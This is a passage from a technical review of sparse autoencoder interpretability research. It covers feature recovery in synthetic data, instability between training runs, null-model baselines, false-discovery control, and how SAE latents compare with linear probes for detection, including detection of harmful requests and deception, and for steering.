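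The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each was active on one input in 32, so about eight were active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. In most of the ten settings, some features formed parent–child pairs, in which the child could be active only when its parent was. The SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with no decoder offset. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs per setting, each from a different random start. Each training run had 200,000 updates, and every update used all 262,144 training examples.

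Full recovery required every true feature to have its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merged atom had to lie very close to a positive combination of two features, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 to either feature. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. The table shows the settings in which half of the pairs were nested and about six true features were active at a time. Plascencia's loss halves the squared error, so each $\lambda$ corresponds to $2\lambda$ in the loss used earlier.

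| Latents | $\lambda$ | Median best cosine | Features with an atom above 0.90 | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 75 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 115 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 120 |

The learned atoms matched the features better than random atoms would, since the median best cosine for 256 random atoms would be about 0.34. But most features still had no atom close to them, even though the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, counting even tiny activations.

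Absorption can't explain the failure in the setting without any nested pairs, where the median best cosine was 0.58, an angle of roughly 55°. In the earlier example with two independent features, a stronger L1 penalty tilted the atoms by only about 0.6° when each feature was active on 10% of inputs. The activations probably contained enough information too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that an optimiser with the true dictionary succeeds once the number of dimensions exceeds about $2k\ln(m/k)$, which is about 55 dimensions for eight active features out of 256.

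Plascencia made two robustness checks on the setting with the highest median cosine. Doubling the number of updates raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729, so a longer run would probably not have helped. Replacing the full-data updates with ordinary random batches gave a median of 0.739 and took about a sixty-fourth of the time. This speedup made it practical to train SAEs in all 165 settings of Levine's design, which added 3,300 fits. Again, none recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. In a third of these fits, the SAE had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features. But even in the best setting, only 4.6% of features had a matching atom.

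These results come from one plain architecture and one random dictionary. The SAEs lacked the usual methods for reviving latents that stop firing, and TopK might have done better. The criterion is also strict, because an SAE that found 255 of the 256 features would fail it, but the counts above 0.90 show that strictness is not the main reason for the result. Nesting seemed to make little difference, but it also made the child features much rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

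Plascencia does not conclude that training missed the minimum of the SAE's own loss. The proof that minimisers merge nested features covers two features with optimal codes, whereas these SAEs had 256 features and a single-pass encoder. Either difference could matter, as could the finite training set.

### Recovery depends on the architecture

The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues was fairer to SAEs in one respect, because it set their width and L0 to the true values. When its 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered nearly all. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on the number of active features per input leaves training less room to find alternative representations.

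If so, small differences in how an SAE enforces sparsity can decide whether it finds the true features. To test whether the other designs got stuck at a worse solution, one could start a BatchTopK SAE from the weights the TopK SAE learned. If its loss at those weights were lower than the loss it reached from a random start, training would have missed a better solution. If it were higher, the BatchTopK objective itself would favour the wrong atoms.

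TopK's advantage shrank when the features had uneven frequencies, as they probably do in language. Korznikov and colleagues drew frequencies ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

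The reconstructions could still be fairly good because some features are much more common than others. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE that recovered only those would still cover more than half of it. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Explained variance therefore depends very little on whether an SAE has found the rare features.

### What good reconstruction can show

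In Plascencia's 64-dimensional space, a dictionary of 128 atoms, two per axis pointing in opposite directions, can reconstruct any activation exactly, regardless of what the features are. A ReLU encoder can compute the codes with at most 64 active latents. The trained SAEs had 75 or more active latents in every setting in the table, so their near-perfect reconstruction is not evidence that they found the features.

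By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, reconstruction can show that a dictionary is correct, but only if the error is zero and no input uses more than the true number of active latents. In two experiments, SAEs with wrong atoms roughly met only one of these conditions. Plascencia's SAEs had almost no error but used far too many latents, while Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs used about the right number but left roughly 30% of the variance unexplained. For a language model, nobody knows the true number of active features, and SAEs usually leave a substantial error, so reconstruction can't show that those dictionaries are correct either.

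### Disagreement between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random starting weights matter in real networks. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents between the two SAEs to maximise average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

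Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so a plausible label does not show that another run would find the same latent. Agreement between runs fell as width or $k$ grew and rose with longer training.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to a loss with many local optima. That is probably part of the explanation, but tiled curves or a dictionary too small to hold every feature would also cause disagreement. In those cases each run could be close to a best fit.

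*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that runs disagree in a more structured way. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked whether each latent reappeared in the other runs, again at a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable latents tended to activate less often and to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their less frequent activation.

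Although the unstable atoms differed between runs, together they spanned similar subspaces. A synthetic experiment in 32 dimensions reproduced this with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with tiled circles, a researcher could trust the plane more than any atom in it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real network has the same cause.

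More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that a shortage of data was not the only cause.

Besides allowing negative values, other changes can improve agreement:

- Using a ReLU with an L1 penalty lowered the unstable share below 1% in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, but explained 83% to 86% of the variance, against 89% for TopK with $k = 64$.
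- Pooling atoms from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from there gave a more stable dictionary that reconstructed almost as well as the original.
- Regularising the SAE's weights is the remedy that *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes.

A lower $k$ also makes TopK SAEs more stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none at $k = 256$. Raising L0 to around 200, as advised to avoid mixed atoms, could therefore make the atoms less stable. If both findings hold for the same activations, a researcher has to choose between atoms that mix features and atoms that change from run to run. The same study found that six statistics from a single run predicted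 fairly well which latents would be stable, so checking for instability need not require many runs.

The most reproducible design may not be the most accurate one. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs agree more between runs than TopK SAEs do, but TopK SAEs came closer to the true atoms in the small problems that Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied.

### Which predictions still hold

Some predictions about minimisers apply to trained SAEs better than others. A proof that the true dictionary is not a local minimum applies fairly well, because gradient descent tends to move away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs with too low an L0 moved away after starting at the true dictionary. A proof that assumes optimal codes applies only if the SAE's single-pass encoder can make the change that lowers the loss.

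A proof that the best-fitting dictionary is correct gives much less assurance if training may not reach that dictionary. The recovery principle applies only to a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and nobody knows the lowest possible error for a language model's activations. Even if the theorem's other assumptions hold, an SAE whose training stopped at a worse-fitting dictionary could miss common features that the best-fitting one would contain.

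The exact form of a predicted error is also uncertain. Chanin and colleagues found absorption both in a small synthetic test and in Gemma, so the loss does favor it. But Plascencia's SAEs, with four times as many features as dimensions, never came close enough to the true features to merge them in the predicted way. A calculated angle such as 45° is therefore better read as the direction in which the loss pushes an atom than as a prediction of where it will end up.

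## How can artifacts be told from features of the network?

A latent can reflect the text, the SAE's design or chance rather than something the network learned. Researchers try to separate these sources by running the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system built to lack the structure they claim to have found. If the null model gives the same result, that result is not evidence for the structure.

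### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised everything else. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same token got unrelated vectors.

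Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, based on the text that activated them most. It also used each description to predict whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the larger Pythia models, the prediction scores were similar for trained and randomised networks, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures followed broadly the same pattern.

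One explanation is that the dictionary model can be true of a random network. At the input, each activation is one of a fixed list of token vectors, which is a sparse code with exactly one active feature. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ preserves this structure, because

$$x = Dz + \xi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\xi .$$

A linear layer changes the atoms but leaves the sparse code the same. Nonlinear layers don't preserve the code exactly, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random layers could even make their inputs look sparser. A latent that fires on the word "small" in a random network may therefore describe the network's activations correctly, even though it doesn't represent anything the network learned.

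The SAEs for the largest Pythia model had 262,144 latents, about five for each token in the model's vocabulary. Those for the smallest had 32,768, fewer than one per token. This may be why only the smaller randomised networks scored noticeably worse than their trained counterparts.

One simple measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy

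$$-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks it stayed low. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the control had the highest entropy of all. But only the trained networks had latents that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions.

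*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports another measure that differs between trained and randomised networks. It uses SAEs before and after a layer to compute how much each output latent changes with each input latent. Fewer of these pairs had a substantial effect in trained networks than in randomised ones, though the difference was modest for ordinary SAEs. The measure describes a whole dictionary, so it can't identify which latents are artifacts.

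The contrast between trained and randomly initialised networks is much larger when the network has to compute something its input doesn't state. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves. Using latents that had proved precise on other games, they reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialised network. Latents from an early layer scored a misleading 0.52, mostly because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Leaving those squares out reduced the score to 0.01.

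### Turning the comparison into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the comparison into a formal test. A researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The paper applied the test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, but much of it is already in the tokens, so a probe's success there doesn't show that the network computed it.

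The choice of null determines what a significant result means. Randomising all the weights tests whether the score depends on training, while randomising all but the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. The paper also suggests partially trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. But a rotation can't serve as a null if a new SAE is trained on the rotated activations, because rotating the atoms and encoder weights in the same way leaves every code and the loss unchanged.

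With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.048. Testing against that many networks takes little compute for a probe but a lot for an SAE, which must be retrained on each network. At 12 hours per SAE, a typical time in the next experiment, training 20 would take ten days on one processor.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They built three baselines:

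- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, so training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms, but each atom can rotate until its cosine similarity with its starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37°.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights that never change, so training adjusts only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder.

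They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

The baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a description of a latent, predicts which passages activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single most informative latent classifies a text, for example by its topic or language. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

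However, the headline figures combine the best results of different baselines. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma's middle layer, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
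| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across both models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three runs are too few to detect small differences, so the other differences could also be real.

The baselines are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and the two decoder baselines still let the encoder learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairest baseline for those two metrics. It had the lowest probing score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, which is well below the trained average but still surprisingly many for random directions.

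The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about directions. An atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can rotate 37° towards it and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random atom has almost no chance of starting within the permitted angle of a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. Still, partial alignment can't fully explain the decoder's performance. When the team required each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, an atom that started perpendicular to a feature could reach a similarity of only 0.31 with that feature, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

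The editing scores for the other two layers are much less informative. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these layers, and one Llama baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Similar scores here mean only that neither kind of SAE edited facts well.

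The experiments show that a high score on these metrics is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. If a dictionary with random atoms can reach 0.69 on probing, a trained dictionary's 0.72 doesn't establish much about its atoms. With tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate with a text's topic by chance. The editing test also involves learning which latents to swap, so a large enough group of random atoms can substitute for one good atom.

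But the experiments don't show that trained atoms are no better than random ones, because a weak test can give similar scores to very different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. The closest thing to a published reply is the survey by Shi and colleagues, which reports that frozen dictionaries do worse than trained ones at controlling a model's behaviour on a specific task with a few latents. The chess experiment also shows that a more demanding metric can tell learned structure from random.

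### False discoveries among many latents

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. SAEs create the same risk. Among 32,768 latents with no relation to sentiment, about 1,600 would seem related to it in a test at the usual 5% level.

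Statisticians often deal with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among everything a method selects. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a technique called knockoffs to SAE latents. For each latent, it generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but was made without looking at the labels. A classifier then predicts the labels from the originals and the copies together. Each latent's score is

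$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones score above $t$. For a target rate $q$, the method selects every latent that scores at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

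$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

Enkhbayar used the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M to classify 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative, with $q = 0.1$. The method selected 129 latents. On average, at most about 13 of them should be false discoveries.

A latent is "real" in this sense if it helps to predict the label when the other latents are already known, whether or not the network uses it. A latent for the word "awful" would probably qualify even in a random network, since the word itself predicts a bad review. The method may also select neither of two latents that carry the same information, because neither improves the prediction once the other is known.

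Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal, but the method doesn't support this because it limits only false discoveries and not missed ones. The paper also describes latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, although the method relies on useless latents having negative scores about half the time.

The guarantee also depends on how the copies are made. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution. But one of the highest-scoring latents fires on only 5% of sentences, while its Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. The original and the copy are therefore not interchangeable, and a useless latent may no longer be equally likely to score above or below zero. Shuffling the labels would test this, because every selection would then be false and the method should select nothing in at least 90% of shuffles.

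### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Even an atom with exactly the right direction can belong to a latent that doesn't respond to the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with $k = 4$ and a poor one with $k = 13$. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

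Bal then presented each feature by itself and switched off the matching latent. If the latent represented the feature, the feature should have disappeared from the network's output while the other outputs barely changed. The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never fired, so switching it off had no effect. In the poor SAE, the same was true of three of the 18 recovered features. (The abstract gives a much higher figure of 77% for the poor SAE, but this comes from an earlier run and includes matches below the 0.90 threshold.)

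All five inert matches have the same cause. The network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the SAE learned one atom for each pair. That atom matches both features almost perfectly if the sign of the cosine is ignored, but its latent can't be negative, so it fires for only one of them. The atom was still useful for steering, because pushing the activation backwards along it strongly increased the other feature.

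A comparison that kept the sign would have rejected all five matches, so the result mainly shows the risk of using absolute cosine similarities for latents that can't be negative. The experiment used one toy network, one training run per SAE in the final version, and inputs with a single active feature. Bal also tried the audit on an SAE for GPT-2 small, using example sentences to define 83 concepts. Only seven concepts passed even a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of these was inert. One in seven is compatible with a true inert rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%.

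Still, checking whether a latent fires when its supposed feature is present takes one run of the encoder. The check would also catch absorption.

### Fit and uniqueness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures misspecification by residual risk, the smallest average error that any explanation in the chosen class achieves. Identifiability depends on how many explanations achieve that minimum. In dictionary learning, when reconstruction error measures the fit, many dictionaries can share a low minimum error, or a single best dictionary can still have a high one.

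| | One best dictionary | Several equally good dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Low residual risk | Exactly sparse activations with varied combinations of features | A specific feature that never appears without its general one |
| High residual risk | A single atom for activations spread along a 90° arc | A few atoms for Gaussian activations with no preferred direction |

In the arc example, the best atom is unique, but it leaves 18% of the activations' average squared length unexplained.

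The paper gives an example of the opposite problem. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose an explanation names the units that matter, and the test is to set all the others to 0 and check the output. Naming A alone, B alone or both passes perfectly, so the residual risk is zero but there are three explanations. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because naming A alone and naming B alone are equally small. Richer questions do help, such as what happens when someone forces A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but an explanation that names only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that names only A in the same way, which leaves the one that names both.

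When at least one explanation is exact, adding questions can only reduce the number of exact explanations. Enlarging the class of explanations can only increase that number, and it can't raise the residual risk. Widening a dictionary to improve its fit may therefore leave its atoms less well determined.

The residual risk of sparse dictionaries is hard to measure because a trained SAE's error on new text gives only an upper bound. That error might come from poor training or a weak encoder, and a better dictionary of the same size might exist. Engels and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited width and estimated that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained in one layer of Gemma. This kind of extrapolation gives a rough idea of the minimum, but only for one SAE design and one L0.

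### A procedure for testing a claim

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires on French text and claims that its atom is the network's direction for French. The following procedure tests that claim by combining the reporting steps in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. It takes too much work to apply to every latent, but it is practical for the few that an important claim depends on.

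1. State the estimand. It is one thing for the latent to detect French, another for the atom to have the right direction, and another for the network to use that direction when it writes French. The researcher should also give the text, layer, width, L0 and SAE design, because the best-fitting dictionary depends on all of them. This step exposes a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. It can't show whether the measurement is accurate.

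2. Compare the result with null models. The researcher can train the same SAE on a network with trained embeddings and random later layers. Latents for individual French words would be unsurprising there, so the original latent has to do better, for example by covering many French words. For the claim about direction, a frozen decoder is a more suitable null. These comparisons detect results that the text or the size of the dictionary could produce without any learning by the network. They don't detect merged features, so a latent for French contracts, as in the earlier example, could easily beat both nulls.

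3. Vary the seed, width, L0 and data, one at a time. Disagreement between seeds can reveal estimation error or poor optimisation. Changes with width or L0 can reveal hedging and splitting. A corpus with French recipes and English contracts would separate the two merged features. There is no standard formula for the uncertainty of an atom, so the spread across these SAEs has to serve as the error bar. Errors common to all of them remain hidden, as when a specific feature never appears without its general one in any corpus.

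4. Report all the dictionaries that fit about equally well. The researcher can set a tolerance in advance, such as the usual difference in loss between seeds, and give the range of angles and effects among the dictionaries within it. Some alternatives don't require retraining. If adding part of a general atom to a specific one and recomputing the codes barely changes the error or the sparsity, the data don't determine the specific direction. This step reveals non-identifiability. A large error in every dictionary, especially one with predictable structure, also suggests misspecification. But the step doesn't show which dictionary is right, and it can miss good ones that no training run reached.

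5. Intervene on the network. After checking that the latent fires on French text, the researcher can switch it off or push the activation along its atom, and compare the effect with that of random latents of similar strength. This detects inert latents and directions that the network doesn't use. The paper warns of errors in both directions. Another pathway may compensate when the latent is off, so that a direction the network uses appears to have no effect. An artificial push may also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Merged features can pass this test too, since pushing along an atom for French contracts may well make the model write French. The researcher should therefore also check whether the push makes English text read more like a contract.

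## Can detection, steering and discovery be trusted when the model is wrong?

A claim can be trusted even if the dictionary model is wrong, as long as someone can check the claim without assuming that the model is true. For example, an SAE latent might correctly identify which messages are in French across thousands that people have labelled. The latent's atom may mix several features, and the activations may not be sparse sums at all, but neither fault changes how many messages the latent got right.

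Detection shows how little such a check has to assume. Let $y$ be the correct label for an input $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the guess that comes from comparing a latent's activity with a threshold. The estimand is the error rate on the kind of data where people will use the detector,

$$R(h) = P\big(h(x) \ne y\big).$$

Take $n$ independent labelled examples from that kind of data, none of which helped to choose the latent or the threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within

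$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $R(h)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, whether the latent comes from a good SAE, a bad one or a dictionary of random atoms. If the researcher also uses those 1,000 examples to pick the best of 32,768 latents, with thresholds fixed in advance, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, and the margin grows to 8.4 points.

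In steering, the quantity to estimate is the average change in behaviour from adding a given multiple of an atom to the activation. A researcher can measure it by running the same prompts with and without the addition. In discovery, a latent only suggests a hypothesis, which the researcher then tests with other evidence, so a bad latent wastes time but can't make a false hypothesis pass a sound test.

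Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels of strength, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A claim's strength does not determine whether it depends on the dictionary model. For example, a measured effect of an intervention supports a stronger claim than a successful classifier does, but neither result depends on the dictionary model.

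### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents make better detectors than the activations they come from. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or judging whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE detector, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared it with five standard classifiers that used the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

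The study compared two toolkits, one with only the baselines and one that also included SAE detectors. For each task, the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data was scored on separate test data, so SAEs got no credit for wins that a practitioner couldn't have foreseen. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE detector was selected from the larger toolkit for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding SAE detectors also didn't improve the average score when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some training labels were wrong.

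Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce such a result. SAE detectors won on 2.2% of tasks when every method used only the last token. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's maximum over the whole text but the baselines still used only the last token. Giving the baselines a learned way to combine tokens reduced this to 8.7%.

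Some of their examples show that a detector's accuracy doesn't depend on its description. One latent detected Italian entities with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". (The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Another latent, which fires on strings of numbers, detected headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782. Both scores are valid for data like the test set, but they may not carry over to other data. For example, a latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

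### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 for a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training set lacked. The test set also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

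A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE latent could fit the training set. Detectors with around 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. The team had expected them to do better than the probe there, because a detector limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

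Part of the problem was information that the SAE discards. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat x + w \cdot r ,$$

where $r$ is the residual, so a probe that sees only the reconstruction $\hat x$ loses whatever the residual contributes. Probes trained on reconstructions scored at most 0.0024 lower on data like the training set, but 0.048 lower on the new data, or 0.039 lower with the SAEs trained further on chat. An SAE can therefore look almost lossless on familiar data and still discard information that matters elsewhere.

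After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had first used SAE latents to clean the dataset. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental difference.

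### What a poor detector says about the dictionary

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating them as evidence that the dictionary model is wrong. Marks expects that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give sparse detectors that generalise much better than ordinary probes. In this view, the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Another participant replied that a large performance gap still counts against SAEs, because it means they failed to find a concept that people need, whether or not the network represents it as a single unit.

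Synthetic data support Marks on the narrower point. In SynthSAEBench, where the activations are generated from a known dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regressions to detect the 4,096 most common features. These reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. A gap between SAEs and supervised probes can therefore appear even when the activations have the form the dictionary model assumes, so a gap in Gemma is weak evidence that Gemma's activations lack that form. The gap is still a good reason to use the supervised probe.

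Linear probes are not guaranteed to work either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that when features outnumber activation dimensions, a label that is a linear function of the features may not be a linear function of the activations. A probe can then fit its training data well but fail on combinations of features missing from that data.

Later comparisons mostly show that latents add little when labels are available. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared activations and SAE latents as inputs for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B. On most datasets, the latents' average scores were equal to or slightly lower than those of the activations. The main exception was a setting in which the pressure to deceive involved potential harm. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a few latents can detect toxic text well in several languages. The researchers chose the latents by how often they fired on toxic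 and clean examples, then tested them on separate data without training a classifier.

Latents may help more when there are no harmful examples to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) treats the problem as anomaly detection, in which a method learns only from safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. For one such method, switching from activations to SAE latents raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The paper does not claim that the latents are a good representation in general. Labelled unsafe examples are needed only for the final test, which measures the gain without relying on the dictionary model.

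### Steering

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, did for steering what Kantamneni and colleagues did for detection. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, describe its method. For each of 500 concepts, the benchmark finds the latent that best predicts the concept's presence and increases its value while the language model answers an unrelated request. Another language model then rates how well the answer includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

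$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}} .$$

An answer must do well on all three criteria to get a high score on this average. One that gets 2 for the concept and for fluency but only 1 for the instruction scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it on examples both worked better than steering with SAEs. Prompting is a demanding baseline here because developers train chat models to follow this sort of instruction.

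Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that AxBench had used the wrong latents for steering. A latent that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output, and they found that few latents both respond strongly to the input and strongly affect the output. After they removed latents with weak effects on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, making SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

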